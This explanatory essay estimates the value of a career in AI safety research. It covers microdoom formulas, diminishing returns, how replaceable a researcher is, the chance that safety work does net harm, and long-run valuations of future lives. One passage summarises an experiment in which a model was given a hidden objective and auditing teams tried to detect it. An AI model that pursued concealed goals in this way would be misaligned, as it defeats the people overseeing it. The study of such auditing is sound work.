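*How much does work in AI safety help the world?* came with a calculator on the website of the Global Priorities Project. People find it hard to guess the effect of a single researcher, so the calculator asks for three other numbers:

- the total existential risk from developing highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do
- the percentage of bad outcomes that doubling the safety community would avert
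- the size of the community by the time the risky systems arrive

Suppose a user puts the risk at 10%, estimates that doubling the community would avert a tenth of it, and puts the community's current size at 5,000 people. Doubling the community would then lower the risk by one percentage point. That would take 5,000 more people, so each would avert two microdooms on average.

The first number is the risk that remains after everyone else's safety work. Survey answers fit this definition reasonably well, since most respondents presumably try to predict what will actually happen, including the effects of safety research. Using the higher risk from a world where nobody worked on safety would overstate a newcomer's effect.

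One early user complained that the calculator had replaced one confusing number with two. Its makers found the two numbers easier to have intuitions about, but expected the result to be accurate only to within a few orders of magnitude. They suggested comparing the result with a benchmark of 1 in 10 billion.

### Why a newcomer adds less than the average

The student behind the 2026 estimate found only one earlier attempt, a table that Jordan Taylor published in 2022. For scenarios in which AI would be misaligned by default and safety work could plausibly matter, Taylor gave the research community a 10% chance of averting disaster and divided that by the expected number of researchers. With 1,000 researchers, each would account for a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, or 100 in a million.

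One reader replied that this was the average contribution and the marginal contribution would be lower. A field of 500 people should be much more than half as likely to succeed as a field of 1,000, because the first 500 would take on the most promising work.

Suppose that 500 researchers would have a 9% chance of success and 1,000 would have a 10% chance. The second 500 add one percentage point, or an average of 20 in a million each. The next person to join adds less. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the field adds the same amount, the 1,001st researcher adds about 14 in a million.

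Taylor accepted the point and added a correction that assumes each extra person's contribution declines exponentially, at a rate that depends on how much the user thinks halving the field would hurt. In this example, the exponential curve puts the next researcher's contribution at only 5.5 in a million. The two curves have the same values for fields of 500 and 1,000 people, but their estimates for the next person differ by a factor of 2.6.

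The same reader suggested modeling each doubling of total effort, adjusted for quality, as removing a certain percentage of the risk instead, with 5–10% as a possible value. The 2026 estimate's method comes from this exchange, and its default is 5%.

### The formula for reduction per doubling

Call the reduction per doubling *d*. If the risk is R₀ when total effort is E₀, each doubling multiplies the remaining risk by 1 − *d*. Getting from E₀ to a larger total E takes log₂(E/E₀) doublings, so the remaining risk is:

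*R = R₀ × (1 − d)^(log₂(E/E₀))*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*ln R = ln R₀ + [ln(1 − d) ÷ ln 2] × ln(E/E₀)*

The derivative of ln(E/E₀) with respect to E is 1/E. One more unit of effort therefore changes ln R by ln(1 − *d*) ÷ (ln 2 × E). A small change in ln R is the same as a proportional change in R, so to get the absolute reduction in risk, multiply by R and reverse the sign:

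*reduction from one more unit ≈ R × [−ln(1 − d) ÷ ln 2] ÷ E*

For example, suppose the remaining risk is 10%, each doubling of effort cuts that risk by 5%, and the total effort is 10,000 researcher-years. The term in square brackets is 0.0513 ÷ 0.693 = 0.074. Multiplying by 0.1 and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.00000074, so one more year of research averts 0.74 microdooms. Ten such years avert about 7.4.

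A common shortcut is to multiply R by *d* and divide by E, which gives an average of 0.5 microdooms for each of the next 10,000 researcher-years. The first of those years lowers the risk by more than this average.

The formula differs from strictly logarithmic returns, in which each doubling removes the same number of percentage points, so enough doublings would push the risk below zero. The difference is small over a few doublings. Five doublings at 5% reduce a 10% risk to 7.7% under the formula, and to 7.5% if each removes half a percentage point.

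The table shows the microdooms that one researcher-year averts when total effort is 10,000 researcher-years:

| Remaining risk | *d* = 1% | *d* = 5% | *d* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.058 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 0.36 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

The highest figure is almost 700 times the lowest. R and *d* must also refer to the same risk. For instance, if R includes deliberate misuse of AI but the research only addresses loss of control, a *d* chosen for loss of control will be too high.

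### How much research will there be in total?

*Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an older overview of the problem, estimated that around 300 people worldwide were working directly on it. The 2026 estimate cites a September 2025 count of about 1,100 people at 113 organisations, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. Part of the increase may come from counting different kinds of work, but the technical side was growing by about 21% a year.

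The effort in the formula is the total by the time the danger arrives, which is much larger than one year's work. If 1,100 people work this year and the field grows by 21% a year, researchers will complete about 8,300 researcher-years in five years and about 30,000 in ten. Work from before 2025 adds to both totals. The 10,000 in the example is roughly right if the critical period comes around 2030, and too low if it comes much later. The 2026 estimate uses about 15,000, and using that figure in the example would reduce the result from 0.74 microdooms to 0.49. Research by AI agents also counts towards the total.

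The formula gives the effect of one more person who stays for the whole period if E is a number of people, and the effect of one more year of one person's work if E is in researcher-years. In the example, someone who divides by 1,100 people and treats the result as a yearly figure would get 6.7 microdooms a year, nine times the correct figure.

### Three models from 2023

In three simple models from 2023, one more career, or one existing researcher, lowers the risk by between 10 and 286 microdooms. All three use a starting field size of 350 people.

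The logarithmic model assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. Adding a 351st person lowers it by 0.2 × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000), which is 49.6 microdooms (the published figure is 49). The linear model assumes that growing from 350 to 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, with each newcomer contributing equally. Each newcomer therefore lowers it by 0.1 ÷ 9,650, or about 10 microdooms.

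The third model assumes that the existing 350 people already lower the risk by 10 percentage points, so the mean is 0.1 ÷ 350, or 286 microdooms. It also assumes that impact follows a Pareto distribution, a very unequal distribution of the kind often used for wealth, with 10% of the people accounting for 90% of the impact. The published median is only 31 microdooms, and even a researcher at the 90th percentile averts 269, less than the mean. (An exact Pareto distribution with these properties has a median of 25 and a 90th percentile of 118, so the published percentiles are somewhat off. The mean is 286 either way.)

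The logarithmic and Pareto models nearly agree about the field's total effect. In the logarithmic model, the first 350 people provide ln(350) ÷ ln(100,000), or 51%, of the 20 points. This is 10.2 percentage points, compared with 10 in the Pareto model. The per-person figures differ because the Pareto model's 286 is an average contribution, while the logarithmic model's 49 is a marginal one. Someone deciding whether to join should start from the marginal figure, but 49 is out of date. With 1,100 people in the field, the logarithmic model gives 16.

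The estimate of 49 microdooms is much higher than 0.74, although both rest on similar assumptions about how useful research is. Each doubling in the logarithmic model removes 1.2 percentage points of risk, which is a *d* of 6% if the remaining risk is 20%. The 49 is higher because it covers a whole career, assumes twice as much remaining risk, and comes from dividing by the number of people in the field in 2023, while the 0.74 comes from dividing by all the research people do before the danger arrives.

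### Should a newcomer use the mean or the median?

In the Pareto model, the top 35 researchers avert about 2,570 microdooms each and the other 315 avert about 32 each. A random member of the field has a 10% chance of being in the top group, so their expected value is 0.1 × 2,570 + 0.9 × 32 = 286 microdooms. An expected value requires this mean rather than the median, because the median describes a typical researcher and leaves out the small chance of achieving far more.

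Taylor used the mean, arguing that people who haven't yet entered the field may have no idea where in the distribution they will end up. One reader thought they could make reasonable guesses. For example, someone with published research and a place in a top PhD programme should expect to do more than someone without them.

Both are partly right. The right figure is the mean for people with the same prospects as the newcomer. In the Pareto model, a person with a 2% chance of reaching the top tenth has an expected value of about 83 microdooms, and a person with no chance has 32. These figures are still averages for the existing field, so a newcomer should apply only the ratios between them to a marginal estimate. The ratio of 83 to 286, for example, would reduce a marginal estimate of 49 microdooms to 14. Since applications to MATS predicted later ratings poorly, few newcomers have good reason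 to move very far from the mean in either direction.

The 2026 estimate makes a larger adjustment, based on a study of Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output. Their average output was therefore about 0.3 times the overall mean. The estimate applies a multiplier of 0.3 to a graduate's first two years, 0.7 to the next two, and 0.8 after that. A first year of research would then avert 0.22 microdooms instead of 0.74.

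It is sensible to assume that beginners produce less, but the multiplier never reaches 1, so the estimate leaves out the chance that a newcomer becomes one of the field's best researchers, which may account for a large part of the expected value. The Norwegian study also found much less inequality than the Pareto model assumes, with the top fifth of tenured staff producing half of the output. But it measured the quantity of research, and importance is probably more unequal than quantity. Anyone who already weighted their research years by ability at the previous step would count ability twice by weighting for it again here.

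### Do returns really diminish so smoothly?

The formula assumes that every doubling of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The main argument for something like this is Cotton-Barratt's "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many separate problems. Suppose a field has equal numbers of problems that take about 10 years of work and problems that take about 100, and the harder ones are no more valuable. Solving all the 100-year problems then takes ten times as much work as solving all the 10-year ones, for the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore yields about as much as the previous tenfold increase, and each doubling about as much as the previous doubling.

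Returns can be roughly logarithmic even if researchers don't know which problems are easiest. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, a field works on 100 equally valuable problems in parallel, each 5% harder than the one before. An extra unit of work is worth about a quarter as much after 1,000 units as after 200. Logarithmic returns would make it a fifth, so the rule is a fair approximation. He expects it to fail near the beginning or end of a field, or where one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

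Some problems have a threshold below which extra effort achieves almost nothing, and AI safety might well be one of them. When COVID-19 appeared, for instance, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would hardly have helped, because neither budget could have supplied billions of people. Doubling $100 billion would have made a real difference. If safety research has such a threshold and the field is far below it, one more researcher adds very little.

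The usual reply is that nobody knows where the threshold is. If it could be almost anywhere, each year of work has a small chance of crossing it, so the *expected* returns are smooth even though the actual returns would come all at once. Early work can also attract the people and money that later take the field past the threshold. This is a good defence of the formula for someone who knows nothing about the structure of the problem, but people who have some knowledge of it, as they did with vaccines, should use it in their estimates.

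Another objection is about teams. One of Taylor's readers imagined a researcher who is 100 times better than everyone else and still can't make AI safe alone, although an organisation full of such people might. At a *d* of 5%, seven doublings multiply the field's effort by 128 but remove only 30% of the risk. Anyone who believes the right organisation could solve the whole problem with that much talent has to reject a constant *d*. For them, the value of joining the field depends on whether they would help to form such an organisation, which the formula doesn't estimate.

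The order of the work may matter too. A user of the 2015 calculator objected that people who join early should count for more than people who join near the end, since some work can't be sped up by adding more people later. One of the calculator's makers agreed that it ignored this, but guessed that the error was less than tenfold, because whatever makes the field bigger at the end usually makes it bigger along the way. A tenfold error is small by the calculator's standards, but it is as large as the difference between a *d* of 1% and one of 10%.

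### Is there any evidence for the size of the reduction?

Nobody has measured *d*. The 5% in the 2026 estimate is the lower end of the range that Taylor's reader suggested, and the student who used it admits making it up because nothing better was available. The student thinks this number almost entirely determines whether the whole field lowers the risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points.

One way to check whether 5–10% is plausible is to assume we know little about how hard the problem is. Suppose the total work needed to make AI safe could fall anywhere within a range of six orders of magnitude (powers of ten), each equally likely. Doubling the work done so far covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it has a 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5%, chance of solving the problem. If the range is only three orders of magnitude, the chance is 10%. Cotton-Barratt uses ranges of three and six orders of magnitude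 as examples in his 2015 paper, though not to calculate *d*.

The match with the suggested range is mildly reassuring, but the result isn't based on any information about AI. The chance per doubling also changes as the field progresses. If a field has worked through half of a range of six orders of magnitude without success, only three orders remain, and the next doubling has a 10% chance of success. But if there is a 50% chance that no achievable amount of research would be enough, the original 5% falls to 2.5%. Cotton-Barratt warned that his models depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, and that their conclusions could change if returns declined at a different rate.

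Surveys offer only indirect evidence. Grace and colleagues found that 70% of AI researchers wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, which suggests that they think it has some value. The summit attendees are a better source on the value of additional work because they know the field firsthand. They thought a lack of talent was the field's main constraint. But when they chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14 options, behind advocacy, policy and relations between the US and China. They also leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. A commentator objected that the question about spending on different risks was ambiguous, since some people may have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one.

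If the attendees are right, a high probability of catastrophe doesn't imply a high *d* for technical research, and someone who uses the 25% from their survey can't assume the attendees would also endorse 5% per doubling. Forecasters could estimate *d* more directly by giving two probabilities of catastrophe, one for the field as they expect it to be and one for a field with twice as much total effort. These estimates would still be opinions, but they would come from more than one person.

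## Allowing for replacement and for research that does harm

The estimate of 0.74 microdooms for a year of research assumes that a newcomer adds a full year to the field's total. If the newcomer takes a job that someone else would have done, the total rises by less, and the counterfactual share corrects for this. The estimate also assumes that the research helps, but some safety research may make a catastrophe more likely.

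### What a replaceable researcher adds

Suppose that Ana and Ben apply for the same research post. Ana would produce 1 unit of useful research a year and Ben would produce 0.8, so hiring Ana gains 0.2 units. Ben then takes a post at another organisation, where he produces 0.3 units more than the person who would otherwise have had it. Ana's contribution is the difference between the two candidates plus whatever Ben adds elsewhere:

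*(1 − 0.8) + 0.3 = 0.5*

Ana's counterfactual share is therefore 50%. If Ben had left AI safety altogether, it would have been 20%.

Ben adds 0.3 because his new post would otherwise have gone to Carla, who produces 0.5 units to his 0.8 and now leaves the field. Adding Ana's 1 − 0.8 to Ben's 0.8 − 0.5 cancels Ben's output and leaves 1 − 0.5. If each person is equally productive in any post, Ana's contribution is her own output minus that of the person who ends up outside the field, however long the chain. If the chain ends with a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, nobody leaves, and Ana's share is 100%.

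The 2026 estimate counts 30% of a newcomer's work as additional, a figure its student author calls a judgement call. It is right if the person who ends up outside the field would have done 70% as much as the newcomer. Applying it reduces 0.74 microdooms to 0.22, and a separate multiplier for a graduate's first year reduces this to 0.07.

Employers can also pick the wrong person. If Ana looks better on paper but would produce only 0.7 units a year, and Ben leaves the field when she gets the job, the field loses 0.1 units a year even though all of Ana's research is useful. Being chosen is still some evidence of being the better candidate, so the expected difference in output between the person hired and the runner-up is positive. But it is probably smaller than the difference on paper, since applications to MATS predicted mentors' later ratings poorly.

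### Are applicants or posts scarce?

If organisations have money for posts but can't find good enough people, close to 100% of a strong applicant's work would not have happened without them. If good applicants outnumber the posts, most of what a new hire does would have happened anyway.

Leaders in the field mostly describe the first situation. Attendees of the February 2026 summit, for example, named talent, not funding, as the main constraint. That conclusion came from memos the attendees had written, not from a survey question, and one critic objected that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views.

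The figures for beginners look more like the second situation. In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 63 applicants who received no offer, so MATS could probably have filled most declined places with other applicants mentors had wanted.

Both can be true if experienced people are scarce and beginners are not. One summit attendee thought it much more important to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations than to recruit more juniors. A person who can supervise others may even have a share above 100%. For instance, a new research lead might produce 1 unit and make room for four juniors who would otherwise have been outside the field. If each junior adds 0.3 units, the lead's arrival adds 2.2 units in total.

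The student behind the 2026 estimate cites growth rates from MATS as evidence that newcomers are not fully replaceable. Applications were growing 1.8-fold a year and the number of working researchers only 1.25-fold. These rates could equally support the opposite conclusion, because applications per researcher were rising by 44% a year (1.8 ÷ 1.25 = 1.44), which should make replacements easier to find unless most of the extra applicants are too weak to hire.

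Jordan Taylor, who made the 2022 table of career estimates, thought replacement mattered less in AI safety than in most fields because the field had so much room to grow. He expected it to matter more if money became the main constraint. The room to grow is a good reason not to set the share near zero, but a beginner in 2026 faces far more competition than one in 2022 did.

### Why nobody has measured the share

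No one can measure the share directly, because that would require comparing what the field achieves with a person and without them, and only one of these happens. An employer can say how much better its new hire looked than the runner-up, but it can't see how the runner-up would have done the job, and it rarely learns what the runner-up did next.

A training programme could improve the estimates for the earlier steps by drawing lots among borderline applicants and following those who got a place and those who didn't for several years. This would show how much a place changes a person's own career. It wouldn't show the effect on the field, because some of those who lost the draw would take posts that people outside the study would otherwise have filled. The programme would also need to measure how much each person's research contributed to safety, and no accepted measure exists.

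Applicants can still improve on a flat guess by asking the employer what would happen if they turned down the job. Suppose the post has a 40% chance of staying empty, which would make the share 100%, and a 60% chance of going to someone else, which would make it 30%. The expected share is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, almost twice the 2026 estimate's figure.

### Letting the effect be negative

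One reader of the 2026 estimate thought that its biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does net harm. Including it requires a second term:

*expected effect = chance of helping × benefit − chance of harming × harm*

The student suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of the field reduces the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that each doubling increases it by 10%. The expected reduction per doubling is then 0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 10% = 8%. With a remaining risk of 10% and a total effort of 10,000 researcher-years, one more year of research would avert about 1.2 microdooms, compared with 1.5 if harm were impossible.

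A 10% chance of harm therefore lowers the estimate by about a fifth, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. The table shows how the estimate changes as the chance of harm rises, assuming the benefit stays at 10% per doubling and the research always either helps or harms.

| Chance that the research harms | Expected reduction per doubling if harm and benefit are equally large | Increase in risk per doubling at which the expected effect is zero |
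|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 90% |
| 20% | 6% | 40% |
| 30% | 4% | 23% |
| 40% | 2% | 15% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% |

The expected effect is zero when the chance of helping times the benefit equals the chance of harming times the harm. If the research has a 90% chance of helping and a 10% chance of harming, the harm would have to be nine times as large as the benefit to cancel it out. Adding a chance that the research has no effect brings the result closer to zero but doesn't change its sign.

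The estimate is most sensitive to changes in the chance of harm when the chances of harm and benefit are close. If harm and benefit are equally large, raising the chance of harm from 40% to 45% halves the estimate, while raising it from 10% to 15% lowers the estimate by only an eighth.

### How Rethink Priorities' model treats the sign

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, built the possibility of harm into its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in 2023. The model compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, and the model draws 150,000 random combinations of values. With each combination, a project may succeed, do nothing or do harm.

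In 2026, a commenter on the student's estimate listed the model's default settings for a small AI misalignment project. The project had a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If it did have an effect, there was a 70% chance that the effect was good and a 30% chance that it was bad. The harm also had a default size, apparently 30% of the benefit. The expected effect, as a fraction of the full benefit, is then:

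*0.036 × (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.022*

Without the harm, it would be 0.025, so these defaults reduce the project's value by about 13%. If the harm were as large as the benefit, the reduction would be 43%. The defaults are placeholders that users can change, and they don't come from any record of past projects.

They do show why simulations of such projects are unstable. One user quoted a reduction in existential risk of 1 to 55 in a million for the small project. Even a reduction of 55 in a million would change the outcome of only about eight runs in 150,000, or fewer than one once the 96.4% is included. Rethink Priorities found that, for a long future, the estimated value of existential risk projects switched between positive and negative across sets of 150,000 runs, and stabilized only after billions of runs.

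The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, who worked on the project, describes a more pessimistic scenario in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). In this scenario, by a colleague, Laura Duffy, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect and a 55% chance that the effect, if there is one, is good. Duffy assumed that the harm would be smaller than the benefit. If the two were equally large, the expected effect would be 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 2% of the full benefit, compared with 11% if harm were ignored.

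The model also draws each quantity independently, and Rethink Priorities warns that overlooked correlations could reverse the model's results. The same problem affects the 90/10 example. Suppose the research is harmful mainly in worlds that are already dangerous, so the remaining risk is 30% if the research harms and 7.8% if it helps. The average risk is still 10%, but the value of a year of research falls from 1.2 microdooms to 0.65, because the harm now applies to a much larger risk.

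People who particularly want to avoid doing harm will value these projects even less. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares a risky existential risk project with a safer one that has a smaller expected benefit. Under two of its models, even slight aversion to causing harm or achieving nothing made the risky project worse than doing nothing. The safer project stayed worthwhile at low levels of aversion but not at moderate ones. Under one of those models, a person would fund neither project if they needed at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up the certainty of saving 10. Someone who maximised expected value would take that gamble at any chance above 1%.

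In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a newer model that scores charitable funds instead of single projects, so it has no direct equivalent of the small misalignment project. It evaluates each fund under eight attitudes to risk, some of which give extra weight to avoiding harm. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* lists as a limitation that, when a fund's extra spending becomes less effective, the model doesn't distinguish between a falling chance of success and a rising chance of backfiring. Either can lower the expected value by the same amount, but only the second should especially worry someone who is averse to doing harm.

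### Does safety research speed up AI?

The reader who raised the possibility of harm thought people shouldn't start a career in AI safety until they can explain how past safety work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it. He considered this a better response than adjusting the student's numbers.

His own explanation was that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. A likely example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop it, and it later helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT.

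Speeding up AI does harm partly by leaving less time for other safety research. A field of 1,100 people does ten researcher-years of work in about 3.3 days. A researcher who works for ten years but brings the dangerous systems forward by 3.3 days therefore prevents as much work as they add. If the field keeps growing by 21% a year, by 2030 bringing the systems forward by less than a day and a half would cause the same loss.

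An ordinary researcher is unlikely to change the date by that much. Suppose that 20,000 people work on making AI more capable and that progress is proportional to their number. Someone who joined them for ten years would bring the date forward by 10/20,000 of a year, or a little over four hours. To bring it forward by 3.3 days, they would have to be about 18 times as productive as the average person in that group. The argument is therefore much stronger against a rare, widely adopted technique than against a typical safety paper.

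The strongest reply is that companies want models that follow instructions and would have developed such techniques anyway. Safety researchers are then responsible only for bringing the techniques forward, which reduces both the harm and the benefit of their work. If a company would have made the same discovery a year later, the estimate should count only the effects of having it a year early, for both the safer model and the faster progress.

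### Did concern about AI risk help to create the frontier companies?

Some people in effective altruism think the movement's largest effect on AI may have been to help start the race to build it. On this view, early warnings about powerful AI made founders and investors take the technology seriously, and people worried about safety introduced DeepMind's co-founders to each other and supported the founding of OpenAI. One commenter found this plausible but said he hadn't examined the history closely enough to judge it.

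Even if the story is true, it is weak evidence about the value of a career that starts now, because the companies already exist and a new researcher can't undo their founding by staying away. An estimate of the newcomer's future contribution should therefore leave out both the field's past harm and its past successes.

The flow of talent into AI companies remains a concern, however. One summit attendee thought that most safety fellowships act as internship programmes for these companies. In a career tree, a move to capabilities work is the branch with a negative value. If a year of a person's safety work counts as 1, a 90% chance of staying in safety adds 0.9, and a 10% chance of moving to capabilities work that does three times as much harm per year as their safety work does good subtracts 0.3.

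### Can research make people feel too safe?

Safety research could also reassure governments and companies when they should be worried. Researchers have reasons to speak well of their field, their colleagues and the companies that might hire them. If a weak safety technique leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back, the technique has increased the risk, even if it makes the model slightly safer.

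The best reply is that research also uncovers dangers that people would otherwise miss. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, three teams with access to a model's internal workings and training data found an objective that other researchers had hidden in it. A fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed to find it. The experiment supports both sides, because the first three teams gave a correct warning, but a company that relied on the fourth would have been falsely reassured. The test was also artificial, and one sceptic compared it to killing cancer cells in a petri dish.

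A related worry is that fixing small failures removes warnings that would have led people to prepare for larger ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made this point about catastrophes in general, but he considers it unclear whether smaller disasters make the worst ones less likely. Relying on this argument means accepting a definite harm now for the sake of preparations that people may never make.

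### Does easy work crowd out harder work?

The same reader was less sure about a fourth kind of harm. Research on today's models offers quick results and may draw people away from the harder problem of controlling systems much more capable than humans. If so, the field could keep growing while work on the most important problem shrinks.

Research on current models draws people away from the harder problem only if they would otherwise have worked on it. A newcomer who would have been a software engineer, for example, is not a loss. When someone does switch, the loss grows if their success persuades others to follow. Today's models also let researchers test ideas that they could otherwise only argue about, which may help with later systems. No one has good data on how many researchers have switched, so the concern about losing them is more useful for choosing a topic than for setting a figure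 for the whole field.

The chance of harm varies widely between projects, so a newcomer doesn't have to accept the field's average. Clatterbuck ranks types of AI work but warns that the ranking is speculative. In it, governance and evaluations look fairly safe, a pause in AI development is riskier because it might let less careful developers get ahead, and building new abilities for AI agents looks bad under several kinds of risk aversion. Evaluations can still give false assurance, but a researcher can reduce that risk by publishing what a test would have missed.

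## Putting a value on an averted catastrophe

The last factor in the formula converts microdooms into lives, and the choice of whose lives to count changes the result more than any other choice in the estimate. In the running example, a year of research averts 0.22 microdooms after allowing for replacement. That is about 1,800 lives if only people alive today count, and more than 10²⁹ if everyone who could ever live in the Milky Way counts.

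### People alive today

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that about $5,000 spent on bed nets saves one person from malaria. At that price, the 8,000 present lives that one microdoom represents are worth $40 million, and 0.22 microdooms are worth $8.8 million. That is far more than a researcher's salary, so on these inputs the case for the career doesn't depend on counting future generations.

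Bed nets mostly save young children, while extinction would kill people of every age, so it may be fairer to count years of life. If the average person has 40 years left, saving 8,000 lives saves 320,000 years of life. At $100 per year of life saved, a rough benchmark for good global health charities, that comes to $32 million.

Two other corrections can matter more. If half of the existential catastrophes in the estimate would leave people alive under a permanent and terrible regime, averting one microdoom saves only 4,000 lives, plus the value of sparing others that regime. A catastrophe in 2090 would mostly kill people who haven't been born yet, so an estimate that counts only people alive today should give late catastrophes less weight.

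### Later generations

Suppose that *B* people are born in each generation and that, if AI doesn't end humanity, something else has a chance *q* of doing so in each generation. The next generation is born for certain, the one after it with probability 1 − *q*, the one after that with probability (1 − *q*)², and so on. The expected number of generations is the sum of these probabilities, 1/*q*, so the expected number of future births is:

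*births per generation ÷ risk per generation*

If each generation has 4 billion births and a 5% risk, the total is 80 billion people, and one microdoom is worth 80,000 lives. A career calculator from 2026 uses a similar total, 90 billion. Lowering the risk to 0.5% raises the total to 800 billion. Births and risk can also be measured per century, provided both refer to the same period.

The formula also assumes that the number of births stays constant, which demographers doubt. The philosopher David Thorstad reviews their projections in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), a critique of long-run estimates. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and have about 2.3 now. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. One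 microdoom would then be worth 20,000 to 30,000 future lives, around three times the figure for people alive today.

Groups that have many children might eventually reverse the decline, or technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups with the most children, and that washing machines and disposable diapers didn't stop the decline. These are good reasons not to assume a rebound within a few generations, but they are much weaker over thousands of years, or for digital minds, which people could copy instead of raising.

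### Astronomical populations

Some philosophers start from the number of people that the available space and resources could support. In 2013 Nick Bostrom described what he considered a conservative scenario, in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. With lifespans of 100 years, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. A microdoom is a reduction 100 times as large, so it would be worth at least 10 billion lives.

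In 2021 Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill assumed that Earth could support 10 billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries, the solar system 10¹⁹ per century for 100 million centuries, and the Milky Way 10²⁵ per century for 100 billion centuries. The table shows the total for each region, along with Thorstad's recalculations for a constant risk of extinction per century.

| Scenario | Future lives with no other risks | Value of one microdoom with no other risks | Future lives at 1% risk per century | Future lives at 20% risk per century |
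|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁰ lives | 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ lives | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Solar system | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ lives | 10²¹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10³⁰ lives | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁵ |

At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive only four more centuries. The last column is therefore four times the population per century, whether the scenario could have lasted a million years or a billion. The figures for the larger scenarios are still too high, because they assume that people fill the galaxy from the start. If settling it took 10,000 years, humanity would have about a 1 in 5 billion chance of lasting that long.

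### Why the level of risk can cancel out

The philosopher Toby Ord devised a simple model of this effect, and Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, works out what follows from it. Each century of human existence is worth *v*, each carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this century and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is:

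*V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r*

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*) × *r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *V* for everything afterwards, which adds up to *v* ÷ *r*. The gain is therefore:

*(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v*

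The value of halving the risk doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Halving a risk of 20% raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points and protects a future worth five centuries, so it is worth half a century. Halving a risk of 2% is also worth half a century, because it raises the chance by only one point but protects a future worth 50 centuries.

This affects how much the estimator's earlier choice of a probability of catastrophe matters. With a reduction of 5% per doubling and a total effort of 10,000 researcher-years, one more year of research removes about 7.4 millionths of the remaining risk. If AI were the only danger and the risk were the same in every century, that year of research would be worth 7.4 millionths of a century. At 10 billion lives per century, that is 74,000 lives, whether the risk is 0.38% or 25%.

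For a fixed number of microdooms, a higher estimate of the risk lowers their value. One microdoom is worth *v* ÷ *r* divided by a million, so it is worth 100 times as much when *r* is 0.2% per century as when it is 20%. People who argue that humanity is in great danger therefore weaken the case for reducing that danger, unless they also expect it to pass.

Assuming that later centuries are more valuable than this one makes the problem worse for pessimists. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth half a present century when the risk is 20%, and 50 when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut is worth 4.5 and 49,950 present centuries, respectively. Longer-lasting protection doesn't help much either. Cutting the risk in every future century by 10%, starting from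 20%, is worth only five ninths of a century.

### What changes if the danger passes

Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to pass. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized, existential risk is high now but will fall very low if humanity survives this period.

Suppose that the risk is *r* this century and *q* in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* still raises the chance of surviving it by *f* × *r*. But surviving is now worth *v* + *v* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*, or *v* ÷ *q*, so the gain is:

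*f × r × v ÷ q*

With *r* at 20% and *q* at 0.1%, the gain is 200 × *f* × *v*, or 200 times the gain under constant risk. One microdoom is worth a thousandth of a century, or 10 million lives at 10 billion lives per century. The formula also includes the current risk again, so doubling that risk doubles the gain.

The gain shrinks quickly if the danger lasts longer. If the perilous period lasts *N* centuries, humanity must also survive the other *N* − 1 to reach safety, which multiplies the main part of the gain by roughly (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1). The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by 10% when the risk during the perilous period is 20% per century. The one-century column comes from the formula above, and the other columns come from *High risk, low reward*.

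| Later risk per century | 1 perilous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
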